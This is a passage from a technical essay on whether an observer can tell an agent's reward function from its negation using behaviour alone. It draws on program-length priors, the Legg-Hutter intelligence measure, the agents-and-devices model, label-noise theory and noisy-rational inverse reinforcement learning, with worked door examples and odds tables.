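A one-bit preference for one sign produces the same action as an eight-bit preference. The size of the preference matters only if the helper can weigh the doors against another option, such as giving up points to learn the true sign. Knowing the sign would guarantee a total of 10, so the information is worth 6.7 points to a helper with a one-bit preference and less than 0.1 to one with an eight-bit preference. A helper that used the ascending-sort language would take B ten times, expect a total of about 9.9, and refuse to give up a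 tenth of a point to check the sign. It would score −10 if the agent wanted A.

### The search for a natural language

Researchers in algorithmic information theory mostly avoid the problem by trusting only results that do not depend on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this practice and adopts it, counting as its theory's predictions only those that are the same for every universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that it replaced an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine, so it proves its main theorem about that prior for all machines. A preference for R fails this standard because it reverses in the mirror language.

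Everyone could instead agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a minimal one as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write in their favourite languages by adding an interpreter. This is a sensible way to keep constants small when their exact values don't matter, but here a single bit matters, and a bit fixed by convention carries no information about what the agent wants.

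Others have tried to find a natural machine mathematically. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how likely each machine is to simulate each other machine, given the lengths of the interpreters. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Another idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement also fails to separate a language from its mirror, because each can run the other's programs using the same short routine for double negation.

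### Scoring agents across all environments

Much of the work on the sign of reward in program-length priors concerns the measurement of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework, an environment is a process that sends the agent an observation and a reward at each step and receives an action in return. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of π is

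Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward. Simple environments count most. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts from a program-length prior over environments and reward functions and maximises its expected reward, and that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

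*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents. Leike and Hutter go further and call the measure "entirely subjective". With rewards between 0 and 1, they consider an environment where the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever. Some universal machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. If the good action is opening door A, every agent that opens A first scores above 0.999 and every agent that opens B first scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. Another universal machine gives the opposite scores.

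Their "dogmatic prior" shows how such a bias can last. For any computable policy, they put half the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI with this prior keeps following the policy as long as it expects a future reward above some small threshold ε, so it never discovers that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. On a suitable machine, even "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, or about ten bits if ε is 0.001. AIXI could overcome this bias by exploring more, but the observer at the doors can't.

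Leike and Hutter add that scoring very low on the measure is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser. The agent that minimises expected reward, which they call AIXI's "twin sister", gets the lowest score.

### Dual agents and dual environments

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the measure to environments that can punish. Rewards run from −1 to +1, and the measure includes only computable environments in which every agent's expected total exists and lies in the same range. Each agent and each environment has a dual. If s is the history so far and s̄ is the same history with every reward negated, then the dual agent π̄ chooses action a with probability

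π̄(a | s) = π(a | s̄),

and the dual environment μ̄ issues observation o and reward r with probability

μ̄(o, r | s) = μ(o, −r | s̄).

The dual agent acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. The dual environment shows the same observations as μ but pays the opposite rewards. Alexander and Hutter prove that negating both negates the total:

V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ).

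The proof uses induction on the length of the history to show that π and μ produce any history s with the same probability as π̄ and μ̄ produce s̄, which has the same observations and actions but opposite rewards. At each step, the dual environment μ̄ gives the opposite reward with the same probability as μ gives the original. The dual agent π̄ reverses the sign of that reward before choosing, so it takes each action with the same probability as π. This is the negation symmetry again, with the dual agent corresponding to the negated planner and the dual environment to the negated reward function.

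In the door example, let μ give a reward of +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so that the total over ten rounds stays within the permitted range. Let π choose A in the first round. If the reward is positive, π chooses A in every later round, and if it is negative, π chooses B in every later round.

| Agent | Total in μ | Total in μ̄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | +1.0 (A ten times) | +0.8 (A once, then B) | +1.8 |
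| π̄ | −0.8 (A once, then B) | −1.0 (A ten times) | −1.8 |
| Always A | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

An observer who sees only the doors cannot tell π in μ from π̄ in μ̄, since both take A ten times.

Subtracting 1 from every reward between 0 and 1 would also turn rewards into punishments. Alexander and Hutter note that this would not change the behaviour of an agent that knew the environment, unless the agent could quit. A gambler should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. Adding a constant to a reward function is therefore sure to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged only if the agent cannot end the game.

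### A language in which every program declares its sign

The sums in the table give μ and μ̄ equal weight, but one of them may have a shorter description in an ordinary language. If μ's description were one bit shorter than μ̄'s, its weight would be twice as large, and the agent that always takes A would have a weighted sum of 2 × 1.0 − 1.0 = +1.0 even though it ignores reward.

Alexander and Hutter remove this imbalance by changing the language. They take any universal language and require each program to begin with one of two one-bit keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the rest of the program runs as before. After NEG, the machine negates the rewards in the input history, runs the rest of the program on the result, and swaps the probabilities of each reward and its negative in the output. To negate the rewards, the machine must find where the program ends and the history begins. This requires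 a suffix-free encoding, in which no encoded item is the tail end of another. Enclosing each item in brackets is enough.

POS followed by some text describes μ exactly when NEG followed by the same text describes μ̄. The two programs have the same length, so K(μ) = K(μ̄) for every computable environment μ. Alexander and Hutter say the construction eliminates a bias in reinforcement learning, the convention of treating positive numbers as good. Researchers could have adopted the opposite convention with equal justification, and the first bit of each program specifies which convention applies.

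Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already used such a bit in a practical test. They generated random environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used the first bit of each program to decide whether to negate the rewards. Agents that act at random then score zero on average. Legg and Veness also ran each program twice, once with each value of the bit, which reduced sampling noise.

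With the symmetric language, Alexander and Hutter can prove that

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).

The total for π̄ in each environment μ is minus the total for π in μ̄. Since μ and μ̄ have the same weight, summing over all environments gives Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π). A minimiser's score is therefore the negative of the corresponding maximiser's score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

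They also argue informally that any measure of average performance should have this symmetry. The argument assumes only that an agent with a nonzero score never has the same score as its dual. An agent could toss a coin at the start and then act as π on heads and as π̄ on tails. Its dual only swaps heads and tails, so the two should have the same score, which by the assumption must be 0. That score should also be the average of Υ(π) and Υ(π̄), so those two must be opposites. One gap in the argument was that agents in this framework have no memory to store the result of the coin toss. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, construct a mixture agent that earns exactly the average reward in every environment, and use it to prove that a weak and a strong version of the symmetry are equivalent.

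An observer doesn't have to use a symmetric language. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. For example, a machine on which chess environments are easy to program would give a measure of chess intelligence. But an observer who has no opinion about the sign, and wants a prior that reflects this, has good reason to choose a symmetric language.

### Absolute values and whether the sign is computable

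A strongly negative score takes skill. Someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test knows as much as someone who answers every question right, and may have meant to answer wrongly. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value |Υ(π)|, on the charitable assumption that an agent with a negative score desires punishment. They regard the two measures as equally valid. Υ measures performance, while |Υ| measures how consistently an agent drives rewards to either extreme. On a symmetric machine, |Υ| is the same for an agent and its dual, so it cannot distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser.

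Anyone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent useful by flipping the sign of its rewards. Alexander and Hutter ask whether a program could compute the sign of Υ(π) from a description of π. This is trivial on some asymmetric machines, because every score is positive if most of the weight is on an environment that gives every agent +1.

On at least one symmetric machine, no program can compute the sign of every agent's score. That machine puts nearly all its weight on one environment and its dual. The environment gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to submit the code of some program T. If the agent does so, the environment gives a reward of −0.51, runs T, and gives a reward of 1 if T ever halts. An agent that submits T only if the first reward is positive gets a total of +0.5 in this environment if T halts and −0.5 if T runs forever. In the dual environment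 the first reward is −0.01, so the agent submits nothing and its total is −0.01. Its score is therefore positive exactly when T halts. A program that computed the sign for all such agents would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alexander and Hutter left open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine.

Even if it were, this would not help the observer at the doors, who sees ten A's and no reward numbers. In the Legg-Hutter framework, the rewards arrive as numbers that everyone can read, so anyone can check whether an agent tends to collect high or low ones.

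### An exact tie between R and −R

The keywords also work for planner-reward pairs. Let K be complexity in an ordinary language. We define a new language in which POS followed by a program returns that program's output, and NEG followed by a program that outputs a pair returns the pair with both members negated. If we write the pairs as finite tables, their programs need no input, so the new language does not need the suffix-free encoding.

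There are two ways to produce (p, R) in the new language. One is POS followed by a program for (p, R), and the other is NEG followed by a program for (−p, −R). The complexity of (p, R) in the new language is therefore

K′(p, R) = 1 + min(K(p, R), K(−p, −R)).

Swapping (p, R) and (−p, −R) leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so K′(−p, −R) = K′(p, R). If the original shortest programs took 20 and 23 bits, both pairs now take 21 bits, and odds of 8 to 1 become even. No pair's shortest program grows by more than one bit. The tie also holds for priors that sum the weights of all programs, not just the shortest, because every POS program for one pair has a NEG program of the same length for the other.

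An exact tie gives the helper no reason to prefer one policy over another. Every pair compatible with the observed behaviour has the same weight as its negation, which is also compatible, so the probability-weighted average of the reward functions is zero. Every policy then has an expected return of zero, in the original environment and in any new one with the same states and actions.

### Negating twice and negating once

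The NEG keyword applies double negation to a pair, replacing (p, R) with (−p, −R). The agent still takes door A. Double negation never takes much code because it changes only the description of the agent. A short piece of code can negate any reward function before passing it to any planner, however complicated.

Single negation replaces p with −p or R with −R, but not both. It turns a maximiser of R into a minimiser of R, which takes door B. This requires little extra code in the planner-reward formalism, where a planner by definition accepts any reward function. For a real agent, it requires little extra code only if the agent takes its reward as a separate input. AIXI does, so negating the rewards it receives is enough to make it minimise the original reward.

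The training process in the 2019 sign bug also took its reward as a separate input. One network, the writer, produced text, and another scored it. Ideally, this process gives each continuation of a story a probability proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × e^(r/β),

where r is the continuation's score and a larger β keeps the writer closer to the original model. The bug in effect replaced r with −r, and the same machinery worked just as competently towards the lowest scores. The researchers wrote afterwards that something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the line, could have allowed the human raters to halt the training.

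After such training, the writer no longer receives a reward. Researchers can reverse its goal by flipping the sign of the reward and training it again, but the finished network may not contain any single number whose sign would do the same. Agents built from heuristics are hard to flip for this reason. Suppose an agent proposes a few promising actions and then evaluates them. Its evaluations are easy to reverse, but its proposals come from many habits, each of which picks out a few actions that tend to lead to what the agent wants. Reversing a habit favours all the other actions, most of which are useless, so an agent with reversed habits might walk into walls instead of working effectively towards the opposite goal. The complexity that a single negation adds therefore depends on whether we count the training process as part of the agent.

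This argument does not show that minimisers in general are harder to build than maximisers and therefore less probable, so it does not break the tie in favour of R. The agent that is hard to build is a minimiser of R, which the observer ruled out on seeing the first A because it takes door B. The remaining rival is a minimiser of −R, which has the same habits as the maximiser of R and takes the same door.

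## A prior that contains only maximisers, with a rate of error

If minimisers cause the tie, an observer could leave them out and consider only agents that aim for the action with the highest value. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built such a prior to calculate the probability that a system is an agent at all. They wanted to formalise Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Allowing for the mistakes that real agents make can reintroduce minimisers, even though the prior seems to fix the sign by giving every agent an "argmax", the instruction to find the best action.

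### Agents, devices and mistakes

In this framework, a device is a rule that turns what the system has seen and done so far directly into probabilities for its next output. An agent is a reward function plus a policy that optimises it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of numbers. A thermostat could be described as either a device or an agent.

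The observer gives each device d a weight w_d and each reward function u a weight w_u, and averages the probabilities they assign to the observed outputs y, given the inputs x:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with reward function u would act as observed. If devices and agents start with a probability of one half each, Bayes' rule gives

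P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

If the observer assumed that the agent never errs, one B among many As would refute both R and −R. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent err with probability ε. It picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε, choosing at random within each group. The observer does not know ε and gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1.

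### A program-length prior on the reward function alone

Orseau and colleagues suggest equal weights for a short list of possible goals. For the general case, they propose a program-length prior, which gives weight 2^(−ℓ(u)) to a reward function u whose description takes ℓ(u) bits. They call this "inverting" AIXI, since the observer reasons from an ideal maximiser's behaviour back to its reward function.

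Fixing the planner rules out some of the degenerate explanations. The anti-greedy pair is ruled out because it needs a planner that minimises. A zero reward function makes every action equally good, so it predicts random behaviour and can no longer reproduce an arbitrary policy. The greedy explanation remains, because a reward function can still reward the agent for doing whatever it did.

Program-length weights cause a separate difficulty for devices. A device can contain an interpreter that runs agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for running time. But the framework doesn't penalise agents for the computation they use to plan, so this prior could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of each reward function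 to 2^(−2ℓ(u)). *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) restates the scheme with an adjustable weight, 2^(−λℓ(u)).

This adjustment also changes the prior odds between R and −R. If −R takes k bits more to describe than R, the odds in favour of R are 2^(λk) to 1. With a gap of three bits, they are 8 to 1 when λ is 1 and 64 to 1 when λ is 2. Raising λ from 1 to 2 to balance agents against devices therefore squares the odds between R and −R, whichever of them the programming language favours. Xu and Rivera give an example for their own measure that avoids this bias by drawing every reward uniformly from between −1 and 1, which makes R and −R equally likely.

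### Balloons in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version in a small simulated maze. A yellow triangle could move in four directions unless a wall blocked it, and red, green, blue and magenta balloons were at fixed positions. They steered the triangle along various paths and calculated how well each kind of description fitted.

The devices reacted to the last move and the kind of cell in front of the triangle, which could be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ possible deterministic devices, each of which could also deviate from its rule. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the likelihood, so lower is better. A gap of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

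| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

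The detour to the blue balloon shows why the model must allow for errors. The triangle wasted 30 steps, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a purposeless device would have been even less likely to get there. The fifth path also required a prior under which an agent occasionally changes its goal. Without that prior, the agent explanation scored 92.1, and the device explanation would have scored better.

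None of the four goals was to avoid a balloon, so the experiment could not test whether the method can distinguish a reward function from its negation. The method might have passed such a test in this maze, because a triangle whose only goal was to avoid the magenta balloon could go almost anywhere else and would be unlikely to walk straight to it. The doors are a harder test because the only alternative to the best action there is the worst one.

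### The tie returns at the doors

Averaging over ε gives a closed formula. Suppose there are k actions, b of them tied for best in every round, and the agent picks a best action in m of T rounds. The likelihood of its exact sequence of choices is then

π_u = (1/b)^m × (1/(k − b))^(T−m) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m rounds out of T. Orseau and colleagues do not use the formula to compare a reward function with its negation. The calculations that follow apply it to the doors and are not in their paper.

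The reward functions run from 0 to 1, so the negation of u appears as 1 − u. At the doors, R gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and −R gives 0 for A and 1 for B. After ten A's, the agent has made the best choice ten times under R, so m = 10 and the likelihood is 1/11. Under −R it has never made the best choice, so m = 0, but the likelihood is still 1/11 because C(10, 0) and C(10, 10) are both 1.

The tie arises because an agent that wants B and errs every time takes A every time. It contains an argmax but never follows it, so it is effectively a minimiser. More generally, with two doors, an agent with reward function R and error rate ε behaves the same as one with −R and error rate 1 − ε. If the prior gives ε and 1 − ε equal weight, nothing the agent does can distinguish R from −R, and only the program-length prior on the reward function can favour one over the other.

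The tie doesn't matter for Orseau and colleagues' question, which is whether a system is an agent or a device. If a device has no inputs and takes A with a fixed, unknown probability, their device formula also gives ten A's a likelihood of 1/11. The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at one half, whichever sign the reward function has.

A later measure of the same property also fails, by design, to distinguish a reward function from its negation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much better a given reward function predicts it than random choice does. They prove that multiplying the reward function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the score unchanged. A policy that earns the lowest possible reward can therefore score as high as one that earns the highest. They think this fits the intuition that neither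 result is likely to be an accident. They also mention an optional correction that makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

### Limiting the error rate to less than one half

Now suppose the observer assumes that the agent errs less than half the time, and spreads the weight evenly over ε from 0 to ½. The two likelihoods of ten A's become

under R: 2 ∫ (1 − ε)¹⁰ dε = (2/11) × 2047/2048

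under −R: 2 ∫ ε¹⁰ dε = (2/11) × 1/2048

with both integrals running from 0 to ½. The odds are 2,047 to 1 in favour of R. The same calculation for other sequences shows how slips weaken the conclusion:

| A's in ten rounds | Likelihood under R and under −R, ε from 0 to 1 | Odds for R over −R, ε below ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/11 each | 2,047 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/110 each | 170 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/495 each | 30 to 1 |
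| 7 | 1/1,320 each | 7.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 1/2,772 each | Even |

With this prior, unlike the earlier ones, watching the agent changes the odds of R against −R. Starting from even odds, n choices of A and none of B make them 2^(n+1) − 1 to 1 for R, so each further A roughly doubles them. If the programming language favoured −R by eight bits, or 256 to 1, ten A's would bring the odds to about 8 to 1 for R. The choice of language would then matter only at the start, as in ordinary prediction.

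The usual definition of this policy, called ε-greedy, has the same effect. The agent picks at random from all the actions with probability ε, so it sometimes picks the best one by luck. With two doors, an agent with ε = 1 takes the better door half the time. A uniform prior on ε from 0 to 1 then amounts to a uniform prior on the true error rate from 0 to ½, and the odds are again 2,047 to 1. Orseau and colleagues note that they departed from the usual definition so that they could integrate over ε, and this change produces the tie at the doors.

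### Four doors

When the agent has more actions to choose from, the answer depends on the rewards for the actions it never takes. Suppose there are also doors C and D, and the agent still takes A ten times.

Suppose first that R assigns 1 to door A and 0 to each of the other three doors. Under −R, those three are equally best and A is the only possible mistake. An agent that has −R and always errs must take A, so the likelihood is 1/11 under both reward functions, and R and −R remain tied.

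Now suppose that R ranks the doors strictly, with A first and D last. Then −R makes D best and A worst, and an agent with reward −R that always errs picks at random among A, B and C. It takes A only a third of the time. Ten A's in a row are therefore 3¹⁰ times less likely under −R than under R, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of R, even if ε can be as high as 1.

| Reward function compared with its negation | ε from 0 to 1 | ε from 0 to ½ | Usual ε-greedy, ε from 0 to 1 |
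|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors | Even | 2,047 to 1 | 2,047 to 1 |
| Four doors, A singled out | Even | 2,047 to 1 | 1,398,101 to 1 |
| Four doors, strictly ranked | 59,049 to 1 | 120,873,303 to 1 | 1,398,101 to 1 |

The 59,049 also comes from a hidden limit on errors. Because the model spreads mistakes evenly over three doors, no agent in it can take its worst door more than a third of the time. The strict ranking therefore beats its negation, but it still ties with another reward function, "anything but A", under which A is the only mistake. An observer who allows that reward function and the full range of ε still cannot tell whether the agent wants A or wants to avoid it.

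One half is also not a natural limit when there are many actions. A chess beginner may miss the best move on most turns while trying hard to win, so requiring ε to be below ½ would exclude the correct description of that player. In the maze, the random walk fitted best with ε at about 0.6. Under the usual ε-greedy definition, the limit on the error rate depends on the number of actions, because agents can never do worse than random choice. With four doors and one best action, the error rate can be as high as three quarters.

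### What the limit assumes

An observer may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the agent errs less than half the time. Suppose there are again two doors, and the observer assigns 99% probability to error rates below ½ and 1% to rates above ½, spread evenly within each range. Ten A's then give odds of about 94 to 1 for R, and further A's raise the odds towards a limit of 99 to 1.

The ceiling equals the observer's initial odds that the agent is right more often than wrong. Enough observation establishes that the agent mostly takes A, but the observer must rely on its initial belief about errors to judge whether the agent mostly takes what it wants. With this ceiling, the choice of programming language matters again. If the language favoured −R by eight bits, the odds would still be about 2.6 to 1 for −R after any number of A's.

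Under the absolute limit, an observer's confidence in the sign can grow without bound, which is dangerous if the limit is false. Suppose an agent wants B but has the doors mixed up, and so takes A every time. An observer who has ruled out error rates above ½ will be 2,047 to 1 confident in the wrong sign after ten rounds, and more than two million to 1 after twenty. The observer could not detect the mistake from the data, because "wants A and never errs" fits perfectly. A helper with these beliefs would take A every time and see almost no reason to check the sign.

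The theory of learning from unreliable labels explicitly makes the same assumption. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes a standard model in which a random process flips each yes-or-no label with probability η, where η is required to be less than one half. Without that requirement, a rule whose labels are wrong 70% of the time would look just like the opposite rule with labels wrong 30% of the time. Learning algorithms often also need an upper bound on η, and the number of examples they may use depends on 1/(1 − 2 × the bound), which is 5 for a bound of 0.4 and 50 for a bound of 0.49. Diochnos shows how to estimate a bound from data, but only within a model that already assumes η is below one half.

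In a more realistic variant, called Massart noise, the error rate can differs between examples, as it would if experts found some cases harder than others, but it must stay below one half for every example. This condition is hard for people to meet because their mistakes are systematic. Someone with an addiction may choose well in most of life but badly most of the time in one part of it. An observer who assumed an error rate below one half in each situation would get the sign of the reward wrong in that part.

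A limit on the average across many agents is easier to satisfy. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, study paid workers who answer the same yes-or-no questions when nobody knows the true answers. Replacing every worker's error rate p with 1 − p leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. They assume that the average error rate is below one half, which they say "breaks the symmetry of the problem". They need the stricter bound of ½ − 1/n for n workers, so that the answers are correlated enough to identify the reliable workers.

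Under this assumption, the method can detect a worker who is always wrong. Suppose nine workers each err 10% of the time and a tenth always errs. Any two of the nine agree on 82% of questions, while the tenth agrees with each of them on only 10%. The same pattern would appear if the nine erred 90% of the time and the tenth were always right, but then the average error rate would be 81%, which the assumption rules out. The method works because all the workers are reporting the same truth, so to use it on preferences, an observer would have to know that the agents want the same thing.

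Other evidence can support a limit on errors. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites observations that workers on crowdsourcing platforms at worst answer at random and are not adversarial, although Bonald and Combes warn that some may introduce errors on purpose. Measuring an error rate directly requires knowing some of the right answers, which for an agent's choices means already knowing what it wants in some cases. Evidence about one kind of agent also may not apply to another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

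## Noisy rationality in inverse reinforcement learning

The error-rate prior treats all mistakes alike, so an agent that errs is as likely to choose a disastrous action as a slightly inferior one. Inverse reinforcement learning more often uses a model in which costly mistakes are rarer. A noisily rational agent in state s picks action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

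where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q is the action's long-run value, meaning the reward it brings at once plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards. The number β measures how rational the agent is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe its range: at β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity its choices approach perfect rationality. That range has no negative numbers in it, and this is what lets the model tell R from −R.

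Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually treat each choice as fully rational, given small shifts in taste that the observer cannot see. If those shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choices have exactly the probabilities above, and a wider curve means a smaller β. Machine-learning researchers instead assume that the agent values varied behaviour for its own sake. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both accounts predict the same choices, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them.

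### Ten choices under exp(βQ)

At the doors, nothing the agent does in one round affects the next, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under R, the agent is e^β/e^(−β) = e^(2β) times as likely to take A as B. With β = 1, it takes A 88% of the time, while an agent with −R and the same β takes A 12% of the time. Each A the observer sees therefore multiplies the odds for R over −R by e², or about 7.4, and each B divides them by the same factor. Ten A's multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

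| β | Chance of A in each round under R | Odds for R over −R after ten A's | After nine A's and one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Even | Even |
| 0.1 | 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 22,026 to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 485 million to 1 | 8.9 million to 1 |
| −1 | 12% | 1 to 485 million | 1 to 8.9 million |
| 1 or −1, equally likely | 88% or 12% | Even | Even |

In the last row, the observer allows for a minimiser. Under R, the ten A's have a probability of about 0.28 if β is 1 and about 6 in 10 billion if β is −1. Under −R, these probabilities are swapped. Their average is the same under both rewards, so the ten choices give no evidence about the sign of the reward.

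Requiring β to be positive is the same as requiring an error rate below one half when there are only two doors. When there are more actions, requiring a positive β is more sensible than limiting the error rate, because the chess beginner who misses most of the best moves still has a positive β, as long as better moves are more likely than worse ones.

### The symmetry over many steps

When actions have later consequences, Q depends on what the agent will do next, and its future choices will be noisy too. The soft Bellman equation takes this into account:

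Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Here P gives the probability of each next state s′, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is a "soft" maximum, which for β = 1 lies between the highest Q in the state and that Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

To see the symmetry, multiply the equation by β and write q for βQ:

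q(s, a) = βR(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Σ exp(q(s′, a′)).

The choice probabilities are exp(q) divided by the sum of exp(q) over the available actions. β and R now appear only in the product βR, which equals (−β)(−R). Kang proves that an equation of this form has exactly one bounded solution, so (β, R) and (−β, −R) lead to the same q and the same choice probabilities in every state. The proof holds for any P, and therefore in every environment.

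A negative β turns the soft maximum into a soft minimum. The agent prefers low-value actions now and expects to do the same later. As β falls towards minus infinity, the agent approaches the minimiser described in earlier sections.

In a two-step example, the agent chooses a corridor before reaching the doors. The left corridor leads to doors A and B, and the right one leads to two doors that both give a reward of 0. With no discounting, reward function R and β = 1, the left corridor has a V of log(e + 1/e), about 1.13, and the right one has a V of log 2, about 0.69, so the agent goes left 61% of the time. With −R and β = −1, the values are −1.13 and −0.69. Multiplying them by β gives 1.13 and 0.69 again, so this agent also goes left 61% of the time.

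Some papers, including *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, put noise only in the current choice, so the agent evaluates the future as if it will choose perfectly from then on. In this version, reversing the signs of β and R is not enough to preserve the behaviour. In the corridor example, the agent with R and β = 1 goes left 73% of the time, while the one with −R and β = −1 goes left 27% of the time, because it chooses badly now but expects to choose well later. The true negated planner also replaces the maximum in its look-ahead with a minimum. It goes left 73% of the time, so an observer still can't infer the sign of R from behaviour.

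### Identifiability up to shaping

Researchers have a precise theorem about how much noisy behaviour reveals. In Kang's statement, which builds on results by economists in 2002 and by Cao and colleagues in 2021, the environment and γ are fixed and β is 1. Two bounded reward functions then produce the same choices if and only if they differ by potential shaping, that is, if some function Φ of the state satisfies

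R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

The proof starts from the logarithm of the choice probabilities, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If both reward functions produce the same π, then Q₁ − Q₂ equals V₁ − V₂, which is a function Φ of the state alone. Since R is Q minus the discounted average of the next V, subtracting one reward function from the other gives the formula. Conversely, adding a shaping term raises Q by Φ(s) for every action in the state, which does not change the choice probabilities.

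In the door example, the next round follows whichever door the agent opens, so a shaping term adds the same amount to the rewards for A and B. R and −R differ by +2 for A and −2 for B, so they don't differ by a shaping term. By the theorem, behaviour can therefore distinguish R from −R.

This is consistent with the negation symmetry because the theorem fixes β at 1 for both reward functions. If β can differ between them, the same proof puts β₁R₁ − β₂R₂ on the left-hand side. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, the condition is that R₁ + R₂ is a shaping term, which R₂ = −R₁ satisfies with Φ = 0. The usual statement excludes this case by assuming that β is positive.

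*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts with a noise scale that may be any positive number, sets it to 1, and absorbs the known scale into the reward function. Fixing β at 1 in this way is harmless insofar as it only changes the units of reward, but requiring the scale to be positive is a normative assumption.

The same paper shows that log π is a reward function that explains the policy π, provided π gives every action a nonzero probability. For the agent that takes A 88% of the time, log π assigns −0.13 to A and −2.13 to B, which is R minus 1.13. The paper proves that log π is enough to compare any two policies in the original environment. Under log π, always taking A beats always taking B by 2 points a round, as it does under R. But with β = −1, −log π explains the behaviour just as well, and it makes always taking A worse by 2 points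 a round.

### Known rewards and extra environments

Economists remove the shaping ambiguity with an "anchor", an action in each state whose reward they already know. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang regards this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict anyone's preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances.

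Even a correct anchor does not determine the sign of β. Suppose the observer knows that B has reward −1 and that the agent takes A 88% of the time. Then A has reward +1 if β is 1, but −3 if β is −1, in which case the agent favours A because its reward is lower. In larger problems with γ below 1, exactly one reward function likewise fits the behaviour and agrees with the anchors for each nonzero β.

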